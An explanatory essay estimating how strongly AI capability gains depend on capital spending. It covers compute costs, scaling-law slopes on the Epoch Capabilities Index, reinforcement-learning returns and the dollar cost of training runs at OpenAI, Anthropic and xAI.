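# How much AI progress depends on capital spending

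## How money becomes AI capability

The most capable AI models cost a great deal to make, and most of the cost is computing power. Companies raise the money from investors or draw it from a profitable parent company, then spend it on chips, data centres and electricity, expecting a better model. AI progress depends on capital spending to the extent that the best models would have improved more slowly if budgets had not grown.

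If AI progress depends strongly on spending, investors' optimism is partly self-fulfilling, because investors who expect AI to improve pay for the computing power that improves it. If progress depends only weakly on spending, their optimism has little effect on what the models can do, and a fall in investment would delay progress only slightly.

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing power, so most public figures are estimates. Many come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks chips, data centres, models and spending.

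### From dollars to FLOP

Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a reference point, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single H100 running at peak speed would have needed about 16,000 years to do this.

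Companies run many thousands of chips together, and the chips need buildings, cooling and power. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, with another $0.9 billion a year to run it. Servers, the machines that hold the chips, make up 60 per cent of the total cost of ownership. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, with figures as of 5 November 2026, puts construction time at about two years, so companies commit the money long before a new site does any computing.

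AI developers often rent the hardware they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of theirs and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, by contrast, are part of companies that own enormous numbers of chips. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and the company has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget.

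Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars with a simple formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price of one chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves. For the main phase of training on the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections, one estimate assumes a utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. At a utilisation of 0.25 and a price of $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. With 100,000 chips, it would take 47 days. Across the full range of both assumptions, the cost varies from $120 million to $560 million, so a run's exact FLOP count is enough to estimate its cost only roughly.

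Price-performance is the amount of compute that one dollar of AI chips buys. It rises when a new chip's speed increases by a larger factor than its price. According to Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025 bought about 2.3 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on an H100.

### Where the FLOP go

AI developers, known in the field as laboratories, use compute both to make models and to run them for customers. Training compute is the FLOP used in the training run that produces a released model. Experimental compute is the FLOP used to test ideas in runs that do not produce a released model. Research compute is the sum of these two and excludes the FLOP used to answer customers' requests. A laboratory that uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train its released model and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on experiments has a research compute of 10²⁷ FLOP. These proportions are in line with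 Denain and Wu's estimate that training runs for released models took about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

Serving customers takes a large share of an AI company's compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also reconstructed Anthropic's 2025 budget from press reports of the company's own projections, so the figures are somewhat speculative. Of $9.7 billion in expenses, $4.1 billion went to research compute, $2.7 billion to serving customers and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. Revenue of $4.5 billion covered the cost of serving customers and $1.8 billion of the other $7 billion in expenses, leaving $5.2 billion for investors to cover. A company in that position could not sustain its research compute for long without outside capital.

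### From FLOP to capability

Two laboratories with the same training compute can end up with very different models if one has better methods. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether from better algorithms, better data or better training methods. If a certain exam score takes 10²⁵ FLOP this year and 2 × 10²⁴ next year, algorithmic progress over that year is fivefold.

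Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through algorithmic progress. If the laboratory in the example uses the full 10²⁵ FLOP next year with the new methods, its effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount it would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. As a real example, OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and its small model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on a broad multiple-choice exam. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. This range is wide enough to be consistent with very different views on how much money matters.

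Some algorithmic improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with the amount of training compute. The standard example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. A laboratory that adopted the Transformer but never increased its budget would have got only the smaller gain. Some recorded algorithmic progress may therefore require spending to appear at all.

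Effective compute matters because of what it enables a model to do, which researchers measure with benchmarks, scored sets of questions or tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from models' results on it and gives most weight to the most informative benchmarks. Epoch set the index's arbitrary scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. A ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. As with individual benchmarks, a company can raise a model's score on the index by tuning it for particular benchmarks, without making it equally better at other work.

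METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Epoch AI noted that when the ECI was launched, five points on it corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. This rule of thumb may no longer hold.

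Frontier progress is a rise in the best capability that any model has reached. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's o1 raised the highest ECI score from about 137 to 143 in December 2024. Catch-up progress is a fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. One way to achieve it is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. But Epoch AI points out that this kind of distillation does not by itself produce a model better than the teacher. Matching an existing model with little compute is therefore weak evidence that the frontier could have advanced with little compute.

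### How fast each link is growing

Epoch AI gives these rates on its November 2026 dashboard:

| Quantity | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× a year | since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× a year | none stated |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49× a year | since 2023 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year | since 2024 |
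| Highest ECI score | 14 points a year | since September 2024 |

Growth in compute has to come from bigger budgets or cheaper compute, and the first three rates are consistent with this, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. Because the two factors multiply, logarithms give each one's share of the growth. The natural logarithm of 3.5 is 1.25 and that of 1.49 is 0.40, so higher spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth in training compute (1.25 out of 1.65) and better chips for one quarter. This split is calculated from Epoch's rates and is not a result Epoch has published. On a flat budget, five years of chip improvement at this rate would multiply training compute by about 7, compared with about 3,000 on the actual trend.

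The split is approximate. The rates cover different periods, and the price-performance figure is based on chips' peak specifications and purchase prices, leaving out buildings, power and the rest of the server. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for that figure is 36 to 66 per cent a year, which would put the chips' share of a fivefold rise between 19 and 31 per cent. The cost figure is less well supported, since it appears in a single sentence on the dashboard with no stated method. But it is consistent with spending by the largest customers. OpenAI's total spending on compute grows about 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×, according to Epoch AI.

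Breaking down the growth in training compute by physical inputs gives a similar result. Epoch AI finds that since 2018 the number of chips in a large training run has grown 1.69× a year, the length of the run 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. More chips and longer runs both raise costs, and together they account for 73 per cent of the growth, measured in logarithms. Faster chips account for the rest, though they also cost more each. Average price-performance barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A laboratory that stopped buying or renting new hardware would have missed that gain.

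The fivefold rate is an average since 2020 and may not describe the present. Epoch AI noted in its newsletter essay that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. The supply of new chips grows at only half the fivefold rate, so the largest runs can keep to the old trend only by using a rising share of the world's chips or by lasting longer. If a run would take more than about nine months, a developer does better to wait for newer chips and methods, and Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. After that, the same growth in compute would require more chips at once, and so more capital up front.

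Capability has not grown in step with training compute either. The ECI frontier rose by 6 points a year among models without extended reasoning, and by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch's long-run growth rate for training compute shows no matching jump, so the change of method probably contributed a lot to the acceleration, even if exploiting it took a lot of compute.

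### Three questions about the same dollar

Debates about money and AI often confuse three quantities: how much of past progress compute explains, how much one more dollar would add now, and how long a milestone would be delayed if the money did not come. An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow fivefold a year, so effective compute grows 25-fold a year, and capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute.

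Compute accounts for half of past progress in this world, but that share does not show what would have happened on a different budget. For instance, as Epoch AI notes, historical data cannot show how good GPT-4 would have been with ten times the compute and the methods of its day. Someone would have to run that experiment to find out.

The gain from extra money looks much smaller. A laboratory that doubles its training compute this year without changing its methods doubles its effective compute, which the trend would have done in eleven weeks. Economists usually express such effects as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input while the others stay fixed. If 1 per cent more experimental compute, with the same staff, made algorithmic progress 0.4 per cent faster, the elasticity would be 0.4. An elasticity describes small changes around the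 present situation, so it may be a poor guide to the effects of a collapse in funding.

The delay depends on how long a funding shortfall lasts, meaning how long spending on AI compute stays below what a forecast assumes. If a forecast assumes $100 billion for a year and companies spend $60 billion, the shortfall is $40 billion. Suppose the invented trend reaches a milestone in four years. The milestone comes eleven weeks late if training compute is half the planned level throughout but still grows at the planned rate, and four years late if training compute stops growing. Both figures assume that algorithms keep improving at the same pace. If researchers need growing amounts of compute to find and exploit new methods, a freeze in training compute would delay the milestone by more than four years.

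## How much capability a tenfold increase in compute buys

Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability. Researchers first saw this pattern in training runs where they varied the compute and kept the method the same.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the result in 2022 by working out how best to divide compute between a larger model and more text.

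Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give the two common forms of the law:

L = c ÷ C^γ + h

L = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β + e

Here L is the loss, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers estimate the other values from their training runs. For Transformers, C is about 6 × N × D, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The constants h and e are the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable.

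Suppose, using invented numbers, that h is 1.70, γ is 0.17 and a model trained with 10²³ FLOP has a loss of 2.00. More compute could remove up to 0.30 of that loss. Ten times the compute multiplies the 0.30 by 10^−0.17, or about 0.68, which brings the loss down to 1.90. Another tenfold increase brings it to 1.84.

Each step in this example removes about a third of the remaining removable loss. If a unit of progress means removing a fixed fraction of that loss, every unit takes the same multiple of compute, which researchers call logarithmic returns. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP takes an extra 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the next tenfold increase takes an extra 9 × 10²⁵.

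Lower loss is only useful if it makes a model better at other tasks. Ruan and colleagues checked this with 77 models from 21 families, each made up of models of different sizes built by one developer with the same recipe. They used a statistical method to look for a few abilities underlying many benchmark scores, and found that a single general ability explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation in scores. Within each family, this ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the line explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in ability. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute.

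Scores on a single task can rise much less evenly than general ability. Models may fail almost every question until they reach a certain size, after which larger models improve quickly. Ruan and colleagues found that several of these apparent jumps follow a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could predict from smaller models. A tenfold increase in compute can therefore add 40 percentage points to one test score and 1 point to another, while general ability rises by its usual amount.

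### Slopes within model families

Newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods, so comparing old models with new ones mixes the two effects. Models in the same family mostly share their algorithms and data, so comparing them makes the effect of compute easier to isolate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with the capability score behind the ECI. They first worked out a score for each of 179 models from 1,324 results on 38 benchmarks, without using any information about compute. They then fitted a line to each of three families:

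capability = k × ln F + b

Capability can be modeled as k ln F + b, where F is training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k is the capability gained each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), and the constant b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To raise capability by Δ, a developer needs e^(Δ/k) times as much compute, whatever the starting point.

The three families were successive generations of Llama, Meta's openly released models, with four models in each. The slopes were 0.18 for the original Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and the average was 0.168.

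The two models that anchor the ECI can be used to convert these slopes from the paper's own scale to ECI points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on the paper's scale and 130 on the ECI, while GPT-5 scores 2.65 and 150. A difference of 0.84 on the paper's scale therefore corresponds to 20 ECI points, or 23.8 points per unit. A tenfold increase in compute raises ln F by 2.303, so with a slope of 0.168 it adds 0.168 × 2.303 × 23.8, or about 9.2 ECI points.

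The conversion also works well for other models. It turns the paper's 2.51 for o3 into 146.7, compared with 146.8 in the table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. It turns 1.60 for GPT-4 into 125.0, compared with 126.2 in Epoch AI's table of frontier models. The upper anchor is slightly uncertain because the paper's 2.65 and the table's 150 both refer to GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, but Epoch's staff said in the online discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that the anchor was the medium setting.

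*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a much steeper slope, 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit of compute, or 15 points per tenfold increase. The paper models whether AI could speed up its own development, which requires an estimate of how strongly capability responds to compute.

| Basis for the slope | ECI points per doubling of compute | ECI points per tenfold increase |
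|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| Llama 2 | 3.3 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| Average of the three families | 2.8 | 9.2 |
| Comparison across models (Cunningham and colleagues) | 4.5 | 15.0 |

The choice of models probably explains most of the gap. Cunningham and colleagues estimated their slope across all the old and new models with data, so it includes some of the gains from better methods. According to Ho and colleagues, the frontier rose by 0.55 units, or 13 ECI points, a year. Frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year, which is 0.7 of a tenfold step. If compute accounted for the whole rise, a tenfold step would add roughly 19 points. But a comparison across models also includes large and small models released at about the same time, which lowers the slope towards the within-family figure of 9. A result of 15 is about what we would expect from combining these effects.

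Time horizon is another way to measure the slope. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models within each of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred time horizons for the Qwen models from benchmark scores. They estimated the elasticity of time horizon to training compute at 0.454. At that value, ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the time horizon takes 4.6 times the compute.

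Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts their capability score into a time horizon, which makes the estimates comparable. The slope from Cunningham and colleagues implies an elasticity of about 1.0. The average slope from Ho and colleagues implies 0.62, and their slope for Llama 3.1 alone implies 0.44. The close match on Llama 3.1 is weak confirmation, since both studies examined the same models. But it suggests that the choice of measure matters less than whether the comparison stays within one model family.

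The two main estimates of the gain per tenfold increase in compute span 9 to 15 ECI points. The lower figure is the better guide to the effect of compute when methods stay the same, but it rests on three model families from one company, with slopes from 6.6 to 11 points. The higher figure includes some gains from better methods, though part of those gains may also have needed a larger budget if the methods were scale-dependent.

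In this range, doubling training compute adds 2.8 to 4.5 points. The frontier has recently risen by 14 points a year, so a doubling is equivalent to ten to seventeen weeks of progress at that pace. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart. With no improvement in methods, closing that gap would have taken nearly 400 times the compute at 2.8 points per doubling, or about 40 times at 4.5.

### Whether returns are flattening

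All these estimates assume that the line stays straight as compute grows. In the model families that Whitfill and colleagues studied, time horizon levels off among the largest models, which casts some doubt on that assumption. They suggest this may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, so the larger versions had more parameters but no more text to learn from. Frontier developers have probably kept the ratio of text to parameters closer to constant.

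To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the formula from Hoffmann's 2022 study to predict each model's loss, then replaced its actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within groups before the correction and 95 per cent after it. Some bending remained, and a curve in which the elasticity falls as compute grows explained 97 per cent, although a more flexible curve will always fit at least as well. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive because it covers only two families.

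Benchmark scores flatten for a simpler reason, which is that no model can score more than 100 per cent. In the model that Ho and colleagues use, a score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

The constant s sets how steep the curve is for each benchmark. Even if capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the score rises more slowly near the top. A small proportional increase in compute that adds 1 percentage point at a score of 50 per cent adds about 0.36 points at 90 per cent and 0.04 points at 99 per cent.

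*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025), a personal essay, claims that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Shukla drew an S-shaped curve through two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵, and the curve levels off near 95 per cent. Two models are too few to determine where an S-shaped curve levels off, so the ceiling depends heavily on Shukla's choice of curve.

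In the essay's own figures, the gain from a tenfold increase in compute also varies with the starting point. It is about 12 percentage points at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷. On the same curve, going from 90 to 95 per cent takes 5.6 times the compute, but it halves the number of wrong answers. On an S-shaped curve that runs up to 100 per cent, the same improvement in ability would take a model from 50 to 68 per cent.

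Another problem is that Shukla takes the exponent 0.34 from Hoffmann's formula and applies it to compute, but in that formula it is α, the exponent on the number of parameters. If a developer increases parameters and text by the same factor, ten times the compute allows only about 3.2 times the parameters, so the matching exponent on compute is about half as large, or 0.17.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used far more data, with results from about 7,000 versions of models on six benchmarks. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated a limit, defined as the score that only the best 2 per cent of models exceed. Pre-training is the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. The models had also been through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions or solve particular kinds of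 problem. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated limits ranged from 42 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, to 83 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The limit on MMLU-Pro was 56 per cent.

The limits stayed about the same over time on four of the six benchmarks, so compute remained a good guide to the best available score. Mathematics was the main exception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, for models with 13 billion parameters, the limit on hard mathematics problems rose from 3 per cent at the start of their data to 94 per cent at the end, which leaves little room for larger models to do better. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge, the limit for models of the same size rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Larger models kept a clear advantage on that test, so knowledge still depends on scale.

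The gains in mathematics may still have depended on compute, because a small model can use a great deal of it if it trains on enough text. When Zhang and colleagues compared models by compute instead of size, the limit on mathematics performance had risen mainly among models trained with the most compute.

The S-shaped curve fitted in the study has to level off, so its shape alone cannot show that returns to compute are falling. The results suggest that pre-training compute improves some abilities more than others. Three underlying abilities explained about 95 per cent of the variation in scores, and only one of them clearly rose with compute.

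Most of the visible flattening probably comes from benchmarks approaching their ceilings. The ECI largely avoids this problem because it has no maximum score and Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks. The best models' ECI scores have kept rising, but better methods contributed to that rise, so returns to compute alone could still have weakened. Cunningham and colleagues consider the relationship between compute and capability close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. They note that public estimates of training compute have been scarce since 2024, so this relationship is largely untested for the most expensive recent models.

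### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

The slopes from the Llama families mostly describe pre-training. Companies now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. They spend more on run-time compute too, the compute a model uses while it works on a task. Reasoning models depend on both reinforcement learning and run-time compute.

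Returns to new methods can be large at first. Ho and colleagues score GPT-4o at 1.77 and o1, which OpenAI released seven months later, at 2.28, a difference equivalent to 12 ECI points. A gain of that size would have taken between 6 and 21 times as much training compute with the older methods, depending on which slope is right.

Later gains may require much more compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much run-time compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute gives only about the same gain as a threefold increase in run-time compute.

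Ord argues that companies could afford such large increases in reinforcement learning compute because it started from a very low base. Suppose pre-training takes 10²⁶ FLOP and reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent as much. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total by only 9 per cent. A second tenfold increase makes the two phases equal in compute and nearly doubles the total. A third multiplies the total by 5.5, even though, by Ord's ratio, it brings no more benefit than the first.

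Ord thinks most further gains from this approach will have to come from letting models reason for longer. That raises the cost of every answer, whereas a company pays for a training run once. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. The falling cost is a good reason to expect today's capabilities to become cheap, but a company that wants a capability no model has reached has to pay before the price falls. The lack of data is as much a problem for optimistic estimates as for Ord's, because scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

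Cunningham and colleagues use a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson to estimate that, in AI research, a one-point gain in ECI has the same effect as 16 to 35 per cent more run-time compute. At 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit, ten times the pre-training compute is equivalent to roughly 9 to 90 times the run-time compute. If Ord's ratio also holds, achieving the same gain through reinforcement learning would take about 90 to 8,000 times as much compute for that phase.

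This calculation combines results from different tasks and generations of models, so the exact figures mean little. It does suggest that a tenfold increase in compute adds the most capability in pre-training, less at run time and the least in reinforcement learning. A company that has spent little on reinforcement learning may still gain the most by spending its next dollar there, because a tenfold increase from a small base costs little.

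### When value rises faster than the score

Logarithmic returns can still justify rapidly growing budgets if each gain in capability is worth more than the last. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, makes this case in his essay *Three Observations* (2025), arguing that economic value can rise faster than a model's score. A model that can complete a whole project may be worth far more than one that completes half of it, even if their scores are close.

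Time horizon shows how this could work, since a steady rise on the ECI has meant an accelerating rise in the length of tasks that models can do. Whether value keeps up with compute then depends on how much more valuable it is to handle longer tasks. At the elasticity that Whitfill and colleagues found, ten times the compute would produce ten times the value only if value grew with the time horizon to the power of 2.2, so that a model that handles tasks twice as long was worth 4.6 times as much. With an elasticity of 1.0, that model would need to be worth only twice as much. Cheaper chips and better algorithms make either condition easier to meet.

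The evidence on value is limited. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, while the ECI has risen by roughly the same number of points each year. But revenue also grows when more customers adopt existing models. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, those surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

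## What each capability gain costs in dollars

A developer that needs ten times the compute for its next model usually pays less than ten times as much, because chips get cheaper and better methods get more out of each FLOP. But it also pays for much more than the final training run, so estimates of what a capability gain costs depend heavily on which expenses they count.

### Pricing a training run

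For developers that own their chips, a rental price per chip-hour can overstate the cost of a run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, therefore relied mainly on an ownership method. An owner can use the chips again after the run, so the ownership method charges the run only for the value that the chips lose while it lasts:

value at start = purchase cost ÷ e^(0.322 × years since the chip's release)

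cost of run = value at start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.322

The purchase cost covers one chip and its share of the server and network, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.322 comes from assuming that performance per dollar rises by 38 per cent a year, which makes older chips worth less.

Suppose, with invented prices, that a chip and its share of the equipment cost $40,000, and the training run starts a year after the chip's release. The chip is then worth about $29,000 and loses $1.07 of value an hour. Cottier and colleagues calculate the cost of electricity by multiplying the chip's rated power (1 kilowatt in this example) by the average share of that power it draws (75 per cent), an overhead for cooling and power distribution (1.2), and the price per kilowatt-hour (8 cents), which gives about 7 cents an hour. The total of $1.14 an hour is a little over half the $2 that a developer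 might pay to rent the chip. In the study, estimates based on rental prices were also about twice as high on average.

By the ownership method, the final training run cost about $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million, twenty times as much as the run, and had to be paid for before training began. Cottier and colleagues also found that the cost of the final run grew 2.4× a year between 2016 and 2023 (90 per cent interval 2.0 to 2.9), based on 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. On average, chips made up 44 per cent of that cost, the rest of the servers 29 per cent, the network 17 per cent and electricity 9 per cent.

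### What recent runs cost

If costs had kept growing at 2.4× a year, the most expensive training run would have cost about $740 million by July 2026. A chart that Dror Poleg maintains from Epoch AI's database puts the most expensive known run lower, at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, which would be about $400 million in 2023 dollars.

The gap may only reflect missing data, because the database has cost estimates for only some models. In July 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4's, a year after the model's release. Had the long-run trend continued, another developer would have used five times as much compute by then, and one may well have done so without publishing the figure. Outsiders cannot easily infer a run's size from a company's total computing capacity, because that is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's capacity at between 1 million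 and 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

The estimated cost of a model like Grok 4 depends heavily on whether its compute is priced at the owner's cost or at a rental rate. At a utilisation of 0.25, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken about 560 million H100-hours. That comes to $630 million at the owner's cost of $1.14 an hour in the earlier example, and $1.1 billion at a rental price of $2. These are rough calculations, and xAI's real costs could be well outside this range.

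Companies' own statements about cost are rare and hard to compare with such estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. That is more than twice the highest figure in Epoch's database two years later, but he may have counted different expenses.

### The next ten ECI points

Suppose a developer has just spent $400 million on a final training run and now wants a model that scores ten points higher on the ECI. That is slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts at about eight points.

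If methods and chip prices don't change, the developer can improve capability only by buying more compute. The estimate from within model families is 9.2 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a ten-point gain takes 10^(10 ÷ 9.2), or 12.2, times as much compute, and the new run costs $4.9 billion. The estimate from comparisons across models is 15 points per tenfold increase, so the same gain takes 4.6 times as much compute and the run costs $1.9 billion.

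If the developer waits a year, the bill falls by a third, because chips' performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year, according to Epoch AI. If algorithms also become three times as efficient over that year, the developer needs only a third as much compute, which cuts the remaining bill by two thirds.

| Final training run | At 9.2 points per tenfold increase | At 15 points per tenfold increase |
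|---|---|---|
| The run just finished | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Ten points more, with methods and chip prices frozen | $4.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| The same gain after a year of cheaper chips | $3.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| The same gain after a year of cheaper chips and better methods | $1.1 billion | $0.4 billion |

The lower estimate of 9.2 points is the better basis for the last row because the 15-point column includes some gains from better methods twice. Both columns are based on the assumption that servers, networks and power get cheaper per FLOP as quickly as chips do.

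The result is most sensitive to algorithmic progress. A threefold rate is cautious compared with Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold. In the 9.2-point column, the final cost is $1.6 billion if progress is twofold and about $330 million if it is tenfold. At the tenfold rate, a model ten points better would cost the developer less than its previous one.

Lu (2026) argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that steady progress at an acceptable cost requires efficiency to keep doubling, because returns to compute diminish. In the 9.2-point column, a ten-point gain takes 3.6 doublings. Cheaper chips provide about 0.6 doublings a year, and threefold annual algorithmic progress provides about 1.6. A developer that never spent more than $400 million on a run would gain ten points in about 20 months with both, but would need more than six years with cheaper chips alone.

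Frontier models have recently gained ten points in under nine months. For scores to rise that fast, budgets must have grown, algorithms improved more than threefold a year, or both. The 20-month figure also assumes that researchers could keep improving algorithms just as fast on a flat budget.

The capital needed up front is much larger than the cost of the run. At GPT-4's ratio of twenty to one, the $4.9 billion run would need about $98 billion of hardware, and the $1.1 billion run would need about $22 billion. A developer could train for longer on less hardware, but it would get the model later.

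### Experiments, staff and data

The final training run was a minority of the cost even for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost at about $40 million for that run, and $90 million when they included experiments, failed attempts, testing and later training. Across GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B, hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of total development costs, and staff, including their pay in shares, made up 29 to 49 per cent. If hardware's share for GPT-4 was within that range, the model cost $140 million to $190 million to develop, or about four times as much as the final run.

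These staff costs are rough because Cottier and colleagues had to guess how much each person named on a paper had worked on the model. They also assumed that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run. Denain and Wu's later estimate for OpenAI implies a multiple of about ten, so the same method would probably understate the cost of developing a current model.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. It does not disclose how much went to training. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracts the estimated cost of free access to Claude from the remaining spending. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for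 training, research and internal use, about five times as much as a year earlier.

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025. The company's draft prospectus gave $7.3 billion, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report on which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* is based, so the estimate was about 7 per cent too low. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year.

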